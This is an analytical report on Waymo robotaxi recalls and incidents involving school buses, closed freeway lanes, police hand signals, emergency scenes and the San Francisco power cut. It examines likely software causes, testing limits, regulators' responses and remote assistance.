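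The design of the exchange matters as much as the mistake. Waymo's software let the car proceed on a single "no", and when that answer was wrong, the car drove past children boarding a bus. A wrong "yes" would only have made it wait briefly. The software could have required a second opinion, or kept the car stopped until its own cameras showed that the arms had folded in.

The filed defect played no obvious part in this incident. The car was on the other side of the road, not blocking the bus, and it moved because a person had told it that the signals were off. It would still have passed the bus even if the November correction had worked perfectly.

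### Why more recordings may not have been enough

The simplest explanation for the January passes is that Waymo had not had enough time to use the new recordings. Engineers have to label them, retrain the model, test it and install it across the fleet, and the first January pass came only about four weeks after the event in the car park. In a January statement that Koopman quotes, Waymo said it was still reviewing what it had learned there. The early failures are therefore weak evidence about the value of the data. The pass on 25 March, more than three months after the event, is better evidence that something was still wrong, though outsiders do not know whether Waymo had trained that car's software on the recordings.

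The recordings may also have covered too few situations. Filming buses in a car park can capture their lamps and arms from many angles, but not a bus half-hidden behind a lorry on a fast road, with the sun behind it and other drivers going past. Collecting that kind of data takes longer, and staging such scenes around real children would be hard to justify.

A larger difficulty is that the illegal passes seem to have had several causes. Better recognition of a bus's lights would help a car that had missed them, but it would not correct a planner that ranks its goals wrongly. It also would not stop a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer, except by making the car confident enough to proceed without help. Each repair could fix its own cause while the district's cameras kept recording illegal passes from the others.

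The problem seemed to appear suddenly, so Koopman speculates that it came with a major change to end-to-end machine learning, about which Waymo has said little. He thinks the school bus failures might be an example of the difficulty he expects engineers to have training bad behaviour out of such systems. This is plausible because the same parameters serve many situations, so training that improves one response can disrupt others.

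The recall report gives only limited support to this idea. The August release changed a prediction method, and the effect appeared elsewhere. But Waymo also described a separate feature for priority vehicles and a correction to its ranking, so the system still seems to have some distinct parts. The incident on East Oltorf Street can be explained without any theory of end-to-end learning.

### Was this a problem of training data?

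The fault in the recall probably came mostly from a software update, not from a lack of training on school buses. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and the company says the behaviour appeared only with the August release. School buses had not become rarer or more unusual by September. Waymo's stated remedy, which changed a priority, also suggests that the update was the cause.

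The update may still have exposed a gap in the new predictor's training, for example if the training data included many city buses pulling out and few school buses loading. Loading school buses would then be out of distribution for the predictor even though they are common on the road. Waymo has not said what training examples it used.

Other incidents seem to have more to do with gaps in the data. The Atlanta car approached a common object from an uncommon angle, and the work on lighting patterns suggests that Waymo thought it didn't have enough recordings of bus signals. Wendy Ju, a professor at Cornell Tech who studies how people interact with robots, told The Verge that engineers struggle to design for events unless they know what might happen. This is a fair defence when a car meets water spouting from a manhole, but a weaker one here because every learner driver studies the rule about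 school buses.

School buses are also easier to avoid than floods because they run on a regular schedule. Koopman argues that Waymo should have put loading buses outside its ODD as soon as the pattern was clear. Districts publish their stops and approximate times, and Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. A car could avoid those streets for a few minutes, or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights appear to show. The second rule would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked, empty bus, but it would also have made the question to Michigan unnecessary.

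### Waymo's defence and the second federal inquiry

Waymo first answers its critics by saying that no collision resulted from these incidents. It also states in its recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. These systems reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a child can step out from behind a bus too close for any car to stop.

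Peña said he was confident that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus on East Oltorf Street, and Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations for passing its school buses, compared with 24 for Waymo.

Koopman replies that Waymo had only about 200 cars in the city. Twenty-four violations among 200 cars is 12%, while he estimates that roughly 1% of the area's human drivers had been caught. He also cites the district's assistant police chief, who said that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so in this respect they are like one driver who keeps reoffending.

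The 12% figure exaggerates the difference because a robotaxi drives all day. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it put Waymo's fleet at about 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per vehicle. That is roughly four times what a typical private car covers. If Austin's robotaxis were similar, adjusting for mileage would shrink a twelvefold gap to about threefold. The adjusted figure is only a rough guide because it doesn't account for how many loading buses each driver meets, but it gives no support to the claim that Waymo's cars were better than people at this task during those months.

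On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with the fifth-generation system, according to *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (Thomas, 2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential and has not yet concluded that the remedy failed.

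Most of the incidents could have happened after the repair even if the cars were passing buses less often each week, because that period lasted for most of a year. Only about nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair. The January and March cases show that the repair was incomplete, but not how much it helped.

In response to the query, Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, its cars went uncited for the rest of the spring term and the first months of the autumn term, which suggests that the later changes worked better than those of November 2025. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and the first event in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to a citation. Education Week reported that Los Angeles's school district had no documented incidents in January, which may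 reflect either better driving or fewer cameras.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of each incident showing the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. The counts would give a failure rate before and after each update, and the video would show which step went wrong. Neither appears to be public.

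## Closed freeway lanes: a repair that did not cover the next closure

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had installed new software to stop its cars from driving into freeway roadworks. Between the start of October and 9 November, its cars drove into closed freeway lanes eleven more times.

Freeway service was still fairly new. Waymo had driven on California's freeways for years but did not offer the public rides there until November 2025, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

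The first incidents happened in Phoenix, where one Waymo on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned roadworks, according to the recall report Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 17 June. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made what it called operational mitigations, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to issue a recall. The recall, 26E035, covers 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles, all those able to use freeways without a driver. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* counted 13 incidents, the number that Waymo described individually. But Waymo also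 mentioned unspecified "other events", so the total may be higher.

Waymo began installing the remedy on 16 June, returned to the freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June, according to the amended report it sent to NHTSA in July.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the second recall notice (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that a construction crew had coned off.

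Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from all of the state's freeways. By 17 November, the company had also stopped using freeways in its other markets. It filed the second recall, 26E086, on 19 November, for 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on the remedy. Until it has one, the company is keeping its cars off freeways, much as it kept them away from predicted floods.

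### Two ways to end up behind the cones

Waymo again left the space for the cause blank in the June recall, but it wrote in its description of the defect that the software could fail to recognise the construction zone or could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

A person sees the row of cones at a lane closure as a line and knows not to cross it, but software has to join the separate cones into a boundary and then infer that the boundary closes the lane behind it. If the cones stand 100 feet apart, a car doing 65 mph passes about one a second, and each gap is roughly six car lengths long. If the software treats each cone only as an object to avoid hitting, the planner can find a smooth path through a gap without predicting a collision.

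Waymo did not mention any competing hazard in the Phoenix incidents, so the cars seem only to have failed to recognize the closures. A ramp-closure sign may be the only clue when the car has to choose whether to take the ramp. If the crew has left the ramp's entrance open for its own trucks, the road ahead looks normal and matches an outdated map.

Wrong priorities can send a car through the same gap even when it has recognised the closure. Imagine a Waymo in the last open lane as a lorry starts to merge into it from the other side. The car can brake, with some risk that the vehicle behind will hit it, or it can move into the empty lane behind the cones. Let *q* be the software's estimate of the chance that the lane is closed, and let *C* be the penalty for driving in a closed lane. Then, leaving out every other risk,

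*expected cost of entering the lane = q × C*

Suppose braking carries a penalty of 2. With sensible values, such as *q* = 0.9 and *C* = 50, the penalty for entering the lane is 45, so the car brakes. If the software misreads the cones and sets *q* to 0.02, the penalty for entering falls to 1 and the car drives through. The car also drives through if the software reads the cones correctly but its engineers have set *C* to 1, because the penalty for entering is then only 0.9.

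As in the flood example, more training data should correct *q*, but engineers may have to correct *C* themselves. They can't make *C* enormous, because crossing the cones may be the right choice if a lorry is about to crush the car or a worker is waving traffic through the gap.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" near a merge because "the lanes were kind of all merging" (The Washington Times, 2026). Either fault could explain what he described. The planner might have moved into an empty lane to avoid vehicles squeezing together, or those vehicles might have hidden the cones and signs. Where lanes shift for roadworks, the painted lines may also contradict the cones. A passenger cannot tell which of these happened, and Waymo's wording doesn't settle the question for any particular car because it joins the two faults with "and/or".

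After entering the closed lane, the cars drove on "at speed", which was also part of the defect. From inside, a coned-off lane can look better than the lanes beside it because it matches the map and may be empty for a long way ahead. To get out, the car has to cross the cones again into slow, dense traffic. Wilkins describes a San Francisco couple whose Waymo accelerated through a construction zone in May while police chased it.

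A robotaxi that misclassifies a closed lane as open can enter it and keep driving, because the same error prevents the fallback from starting. The fallback should start when the car leaves its ODD, which presumably excludes lanes closed to all traffic.

### What Waymo changed in June

In its first report, Waymo promised only general improvements and "additional operational protocols". According to the July amendment, the new software recognised freeway construction zones better and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and reduce the chance of a car entering one. It also gave remote assistance staff more ability to help cars that had entered a zone.

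Slowing down is more useful here than it was in the San Antonio flood, where the car could still drive into deep water at a lower speed. The main danger behind the cones is hitting a worker or a parked machine. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph but only about 20 metres from 35 mph. The car can also slow down before it has confirmed that there are roadworks, because a false alarm causes only a short delay and perhaps annoys the drivers behind.

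Several of these protections, however, work only if the software recognises a construction zone, so a single failure to recognise one can disable most of the new software. The car slows, and responds better to emergency vehicles, only if it detects that it may be in such a zone. Giving these zones a higher priority also does nothing if the software doesn't recognise one. In the formula, raising *C* from 1 to 50 makes little difference when *q* is close to zero.

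Advance information about closures is the main exception, because it can keep a car away from a zone that its sensors would have missed. But it is reliable only when the work follows the schedule. A crew may start an hour early, close a different lane or stay past the end of its permit, and closures after a crash are not scheduled at all. Remote assistance may help once a car is behind the cones, but only if the car sends a request or somebody notices where it is.

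### Why the next closure can differ from every recorded one

Road crews often close freeway lanes, so Waymo's training data probably included closures, but it may well have lacked particular arrangements of them. A closure has many details that can vary independently, so the number of possible arrangements is the product of the number of options for each detail.

The table gives a simplified list. A taper is the diagonal row of cones that narrows a lane until it is closed.

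| Detail | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cones | Close together, far apart, some knocked over, drums used instead | 4 |
| Signs | None in view, fixed sign, lit arrow board, electronic message | 4 |
| Taper | Short, long, on a bend, beside a ramp | 4 |
| Lighting | Daylight, low sun, street lamps, work floodlights | 4 |
| Trucks | None, parked beyond the taper, parked at the taper, moving in or out | 4 |
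| Map | Closure marked correctly, closure missing, wrong lane or hours | 3 |

The total is

*4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 arrangements*

Adding three levels of traffic raises the number of arrangements from 3,072 to 9,216, and separating wet roads from dry ones raises it to 18,432. If a company had 500 recordings of closures, they could cover at most 16% of the original 3,072. The real share would be lower because many recordings would show the same common layouts.

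The count exaggerates the problem. Crews follow standard plans, so many of the arrangements seldom or never occur, and a neural network doesn't need an example of every one. If it could learn about each detail separately, it would need examples of only the 23 values in the table. If it had to learn how pairs of details interact, it would need examples of 220 pairs of values, but each recording contains 15 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen recordings could include them all.

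The harder cases depend on three or more details at once. For example, the cones might be far apart while a low sun shines into the cameras and a truck hides the arrow board. If only one of these problems occurred, the car might still identify the closure from other clues, but all three together could leave it without any strong clue that the lane is closed, even though its training data includes plenty of examples of each.

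A repair can pass a large test without anyone trying such an arrangement. Suppose that each of the three problems appears in one closure in ten, independently of the others. All three then appear together in one closure in 1,000. If engineers test the new software on 200 randomly chosen closures, the chance that none of them has all three is

*0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82*

The software could therefore handle all 200 closures in the test correctly and still fail whenever the three problems occur together. The test was accurate for the closures it contained, but if the fleet passes 200 closures a night, the test covered only one night's driving, and the fleet will meet this combination about once every five nights.

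Several cars may then make the same mistake before anyone intervenes, as two did with the towed pickup in Phoenix. The three cars in November all entered the same closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The seven entries on 18 May may also have happened at fewer than seven closures, but Waymo did not say how many closures were involved.

### How much the June remedy achieved

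The remedy was supposed to help cars recognise and avoid freeway construction zones, but the cars near Burlingame still drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. Those cars also had the additional update of 6 November, if Waymo had installed it across the fleet by then.

That update may have changed little about how the cars drive. "Reduce exposure" suggests that it kept cars away from closures, perhaps through better routing or closure data. If so, a car that still reached an unexpected closure would be as likely to enter it as before.

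The autumn incidents are weak evidence that the June software achieved nothing. Waymo listed 13 entries into closed lanes in spring and 11 in autumn, but it has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period. The fleet may also have driven more freeway miles in autumn. The incidents in the second recall begin on 1 October, three months after Waymo finished installing the remedy. If there were none in between, the software worked through a summer of roadworks before something changed. Waymo has not explained the timing. A later release may have interfered with the software, as the August 2025 update did with the response to school buses, or the cars may have begun to encounter different closures as the nights grew longer.

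The incidents also do not prove that the training data lacked the right examples. A badly chosen penalty could remain a problem however much data was added, especially if the engineers had tested it only on closures with light traffic. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes it to the DMV, but his link goes to the second recall notice. The description suggests that both recognition and the choice of path were still suspected causes in November.

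Waymo's November recall may be broader than its June one. In June, Waymo wrote about construction zones, and in November about closed freeway lanes, which also include lanes closed for a crash or a police operation. Software that recognises roadworks partly by their trucks and workers could miss a lane closed only with cones. That would be a gap of the kind shown in the table, but the change in wording is only weak evidence of it.

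Waymo could check by replaying the recording of a closure that a car entered. Engineers could move the cones closer together or remove the truck from the simulated scene, then run the same software again. If changing one detail made the car stay out, that would be good evidence of a gap in coverage. If the car recognised the closure every time but still entered whenever a lorry merged beside it, the planner's priorities would be the more likely cause.

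### California's ban and Waymo's reply

The DMV's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment. He added that the latest cases came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. The order was partly a response to another incident that week, in which a Waymo appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break.

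Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. The company said the same about all the incidents in the second recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Transport Topics also reported no collisions or injuries from the spring incidents.

The two recalls list 24 entries into closures without a collision, which is reassuring but puts only a loose limit on the risk. If each entry had carried a 12% chance of a collision, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 24, since 0.88²⁴ is roughly 0.05. That calculation treats the entries as independent, but cars that followed one another into the same closure faced much the same conditions, so the record is less informative than 24 separate closures would be.

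Waymo also says that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that average covers all of their driving. Even if it is correct, the cars could still be unusually dangerous to people working behind cones. Those workers rely on drivers to stay out of lanes closed only by light plastic markers, and they did not agree to help test whether robotaxis will. The DMV therefore had a reasonable case for acting before anyone was hurt, particularly since Waymo had already tried to fix the problem.

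The restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED. Paoletto reports that the company must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. To show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, its cars would need to encounter about 3,000 varied closures in a row without entering one.

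Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so it can still gather such evidence while the ban lasts. A fleet that passed 200 closures a night would need 15 nights. A small group of test cars would take much longer, and Waymo might have to restart the count after a significant software change.

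## Police hand signals and emergency scenes: instructions that override the usual rules

On 19 November 2026, the same day as its second freeway recall, Waymo filed a recall for cars that could stop for a police officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped. This recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet, according to Rivers.

Waymo recalled 4,488 self-driving cars in the US because they might not obey a traffic officer's hand signal to stop, according to *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a summary of the recall notice by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. After stopping, a car with software older than the 17 September release might drive into the junction without permission. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

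The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reported that a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but that the officer was then "temporarily obstructed", presumably by something that came between the officer and the car's sensors. Public accounts mention no other events and do not identify what the car hit or which part of the software was at fault.

### What the software has to infer from a gesture

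Signals, signs and painted lines communicate most traffic rules, and a company can map these fixed objects in advance. A police officer can temporarily override any of these rules with a hand signal. To obey, the software has to work out who is giving the instruction, whom it is for, which rules it overrides and how long it lasts.

Police uniforms differ between cities, firefighters and road workers also direct traffic, and after a crash the first person directing traffic may be a bystander. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if someone who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light. A careful designer could require more evidence of authority for "go" than for "stop", because wrongly obeying "stop" usually only delays the car, while wrongly obeying "go" could put it in front of crossing traffic. But if the car stops for anyone who raises a hand,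 a prankster can keep it stopped in the road.

The car also has to work out whether the gesture is meant for it. An officer may stop traffic on one street with a raised palm while waving on traffic from another, and a robotaxi's cameras will record both gestures. Distance makes this harder. If two lanes are 3.5 metres apart and the officer is 40 metres away, pointing at one lane instead of the other changes the angle of the officer's arm by only about 5 degrees.

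An instruction usually cancels some rules and leaves others in force. A car waved through a red light must still avoid a pedestrian who is crossing. A car waved around a fire engine may be allowed to drive on the wrong side of the road, but only until it has passed the engine. Hogan also asks what the car should do if a police detour leads onto a freeway where the car isn't allowed. The officer probably doesn't know the car's ODD. If the car obeys, it leaves the ODD and should begin its fallback, but refusing may block the detour.

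The table shows how the meaning of one gesture can change with its setting.

| Where the car detects a raised palm | Likely meaning | When the car may move |
|---|---|---|
| Officer in the junction, facing the car | Stop, even if the light is green | When the officer waves it on or hands control back to the lights |
| Officer in the junction, facing the cross street | The cross street must stop | When the officer signals to the car's own street |
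| Road worker facing a reversing lorry | The lorry driver must stop | When the lorry is out of the way |
| Pedestrian on a crossing, looking at the car | "Thank you" or "please wait" | When the pedestrian has crossed |

The meaning of a raised palm depends on where the person is standing, which way they are facing and what happened a few seconds earlier. A car that had not learned how these factors change the meaning would make mistakes even if its training data included thousands of examples of the gesture and it labeled the palm correctly in all four scenes. Koopman's example of a person with a hand on a stop sign presents the same difficulty.

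Police also give spoken orders. In May, a Waymo drove through the freeway roadworks near San Francisco. Its passenger, Elliot Slade, says in The Star that Highway Patrol officers sounded their sirens and shouted "Stop, Waymo!", but that the car kept going until it left the freeway.

### Why a car can stop correctly and still not wait

A car can stop for an officer by responding to what its sensors detect at that moment, but to keep waiting it may have to act on a signal that is no longer visible. An officer might raise a palm for two seconds and then spend 40 seconds directing the other street. If the software uses only the last five seconds of sensor data, that data will soon no longer include the raised palm, and it may include a green light.

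A passing vehicle can cause the same problem even while the officer's hand is still up. A 15-metre lorry moving at 5 metres per second hides a person behind it for about three seconds. Suppose the officer has a 3% chance of releasing the traffic in any given second. If the car has no other information, then

*chance that the order still holds after t hidden seconds = 0.97ᵗ*

Three seconds after the officer disappears, the chance that the order still holds is about 91%. Software that treats the disappearance as the end of the order would be wrong about nine times in ten. A time limit would not solve the problem, because the order still holds about 16% of the time after a minute.

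If a robotaxi must see a clear "go" signal before it moves, it may stay stopped at a green light and block traffic after the officer has left. It needs other clues that the order to stop has ended, such as cars in the next lane moving off or an answer from remote assistance. Movement in the next lane can be misleading, though, because those cars may have permission only to turn right.

More recordings would help if the training data had plenty of officers in full view but few who disappeared behind a lorry while holding traffic. If the software instead discarded the officer's signal after a few seconds, engineers would have to make it retain signals for longer before more recordings helped much. Either explanation could account for the collision, as could a conflicting goal like the one behind NHTSA's school bus recall.

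### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On a freeway, police may give instructions with a patrol car. In what the California Highway Patrol calls a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead of them, which gives crews time to remove debris or deal with a crash.

In November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic in this way on northbound I-280 near John Daly Boulevard, just outside San Francisco, while crews cleared debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap and the car fell back into line. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder. The incident contributed to California's ban on Waymo's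 freeway driving.

Potter dates the incident to Friday 6 November. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dates it to Tuesday 10 November, which fits Rivers's statement that it happened a day after three Waymos entered a construction zone. If the later date is right, the car should already have had the update for hand signals. That update concerned officers directing traffic at junctions, so the incident was not a fair test of it, but a car can evidently learn to follow one kind of police instruction without learning to follow another.

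Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before meeting one on a California freeway. Hogan was confused but slowed down and stayed behind the police, reasoning that an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing probably did not want to be passed. A person can respond correctly without knowing the manoeuvre's name or having seen one before, because the police are obviously blocking the road on purpose. A driver who can't guess why can still slow down and copy everyone else.

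Ordinary freeway recordings may teach a network nearly the opposite. Drivers pass a patrol car parked on the shoulder with its lights on, leaving it some room. They move aside for one coming up behind them, and they often use gaps to pass slow traffic. A planner trained mostly on such scenes might score the path around the patrol cars highly. That would be a failure outside the training distribution, although Waymo has not published an explanation that confirms it.

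Hogan doubts that the consequences would have been very bad, because Waymos are good at avoiding obstacles. The risk is that the car reaches people working on a road they believe the police have cleared. Hogan has watched one officer control six lanes with a single car, which works only if every driver cooperates.

### When the car should move but doesn't

In March 2026, Waymos obstructed ambulances responding to a mass shooting in Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, forcing it to take another route, as Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told city council members in April. Firefighters then set up a corridor for ambulances but found four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried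 to direct the cars with hand signals, according to The Austin Chronicle.

An official quoted in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) said the problem ended quickly "without a significant impact to patient care", so the incident is limited evidence of harm. The ambulance was able to take another route, but the delay could have been longer on a narrower street or in heavier traffic.

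These cars waited when they should have moved, which is the opposite of what the recalled cars did. At an emergency scene, an officer may want a car to reverse, mount the kerb or go the wrong way down a one-way street. A human driver can infer that the officer needs a path cleared and work out how to clear it. Software that recognises only "stop" and "go" may have no suitable response to an officer waving the car backwards, and its planner may reject every available path because each one breaks a traffic rule.

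Emergency officials described this problem to federal regulators at a private meeting in March, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, which is based on a recording. William White, an Austin police lieutenant, said the cars often failed to recognise or respond to hand signals and that "their default is to freeze". WIRED also reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, described "backsliding" in some behaviour that had previously improved. If Carroll is right, a software update may have undone an earlier fix, because a larger fleet would produce more incidents but would not make improved behaviour get worse again.

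*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and online videos. Some involved interference with emergency crews, and San Francisco officials said that police officers were frequently called to help stalled robotaxis. The Austin case was therefore not isolated, but these incidents can't be used to estimate how often the cars fail, because people rarely file a complaint or post a video when a robotaxi obeys an officer.

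### The regulator's letter and the argument over edge cases

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to all developers of driverless systems about what he called "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. He listed cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones (NHTSA, 2026). He did not name a company or say how many incidents there were.

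He called the inability to handle these scenes a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use this term for a hazard that arises because the design or its performance isn't good enough, even though no part is broken.

Morrison also rejected the common defence that emergency scenes are unusual, writing that they "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Waymo had said it learned from "unusual events like this one" after one of its cars drove within feet of a man whom police had ordered to lie on the ground, according to Scripps News' *Viral Waymo crashes put driverless cars in the spotlight*.

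Discussing festival crowds in The Star, Raifman says some scenes are "edge cases for autonomous vehicles, but not necessarily edge cases for transportation". A street full of fire engines may be one of them. If so, "edge case" may correctly describe why the software failed, but it is a poor excuse, because the company could have known its cars would meet such scenes and collected more examples.

The size of the fleet further weakens the excuse. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. If a car came across an emergency scene or an officer directing traffic once every 10,000 miles, or roughly once a year for a private driver, the fleet would have met about 27,000 of them. Even at a tenth of that rate, Waymo would have had about 2,700 chances to record one. The recordings would still need work before they were useful for training.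 Where the car responded wrongly, someone would have to decide what the officer had meant and what a good driver would have done.

Morrison asked companies to present solutions at meetings by the end of July, and a spokesperson later said several had taken place. He said human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for doing the same, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). The agency has begun drafting performance standards and its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. California has adopted rules that let police cite the operators of driverless cars.

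After robotaxis added to San Francisco's July Fourth congestion, Mayor Daniel Lurie backed federal legislation that would require companies to staff a hotline for emergency responders and tell regulators to set a minimum standard for how medical crews can move a robotaxi. Such a standard would help even if gesture recognition did not improve, because a crew could clear the road without the car having to recognize a signal. But a responder would have to leave other emergency work to move the car.

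### Waymo's reply and the missing failure rate

Waymo trains police and fire departments to deal with its cars. The recalled software recognised at least some hand signals, since the cars first stopped for them. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp says in The Star that the rate of edge cases is falling as the company expands. That could be true even as city officials see more incidents, if trips are increasing faster than the rate is falling.

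The company also told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is the wrong measure of how the cars respond to police, because most rides never pass an officer directing traffic. If one ride in 1,000 did, cars that failed in one of every ten such encounters would still go wrong on only one ride in 10,000.

Waymo reported one specific improvement, a drop of more than 50% in the emergency calls it makes about passengers. Some of those calls ask police to check on people who have fallen asleep in the car. Fewer calls would free officers for other work, but the drop is not evidence that the cars obey hand signals more reliably.

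No public source gives the share of encounters with police or emergency crews that go wrong. Waymo could estimate this share from its own recordings, but not solely from the encounters its software identified. A car that fails to recognise an officer may log an ordinary drive through a junction, so counting only identified encounters would leave out some of the worst failures. People would have to review a random sample of the recordings, or compare the cars' routes with police and fire dispatch records, to find the scenes the software missed.

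## Power cuts and fireworks in San Francisco: many cars needing help at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and by early evening Waymo's cars were requesting help faster than its staff could respond.

Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But Fortune reported that some cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights on, a few in the middle of a junction.

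The Star and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both reported more than 1,500 stalled Waymos, but that figure counts stops rather than cars. In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer there, so some stopped more than once.

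Some of those stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the stops would have affected fewer than a quarter of the crossings. The software handled most dark signals as Waymo intended, but the rest needed a person's attention at about the same time.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only give information or advice. If nobody answers a request from a lorry, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

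Waymo described a similar arrangement in its letter to Markey. Its agents do not watch the cars as they drive. The software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could proceed with confidence, and an available agent with the right certification responds. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent then returns to a pool that takes requests from any car.

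Agents receive live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. Zoox told Markey that its staff can also see what the car intends to do next. Waymo's agents cannot steer, and the software can reject their suggestions. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto a freeway shoulder at 2 mph, but said in February that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's staff have more control and can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

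Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

This ratio could be ample if requests are short and infrequent. Waymo says that an answer takes seconds on average and that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent responds. But neither Waymo nor the other six companies would disclose how often their cars send requests, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity 70 agents provide.

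### How the requests built up

Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Waymo had designed the cars to wait for an answer in these cases, so some of them stayed at the junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

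City records suggest the trouble started earlier. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it. That afternoon, a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue.

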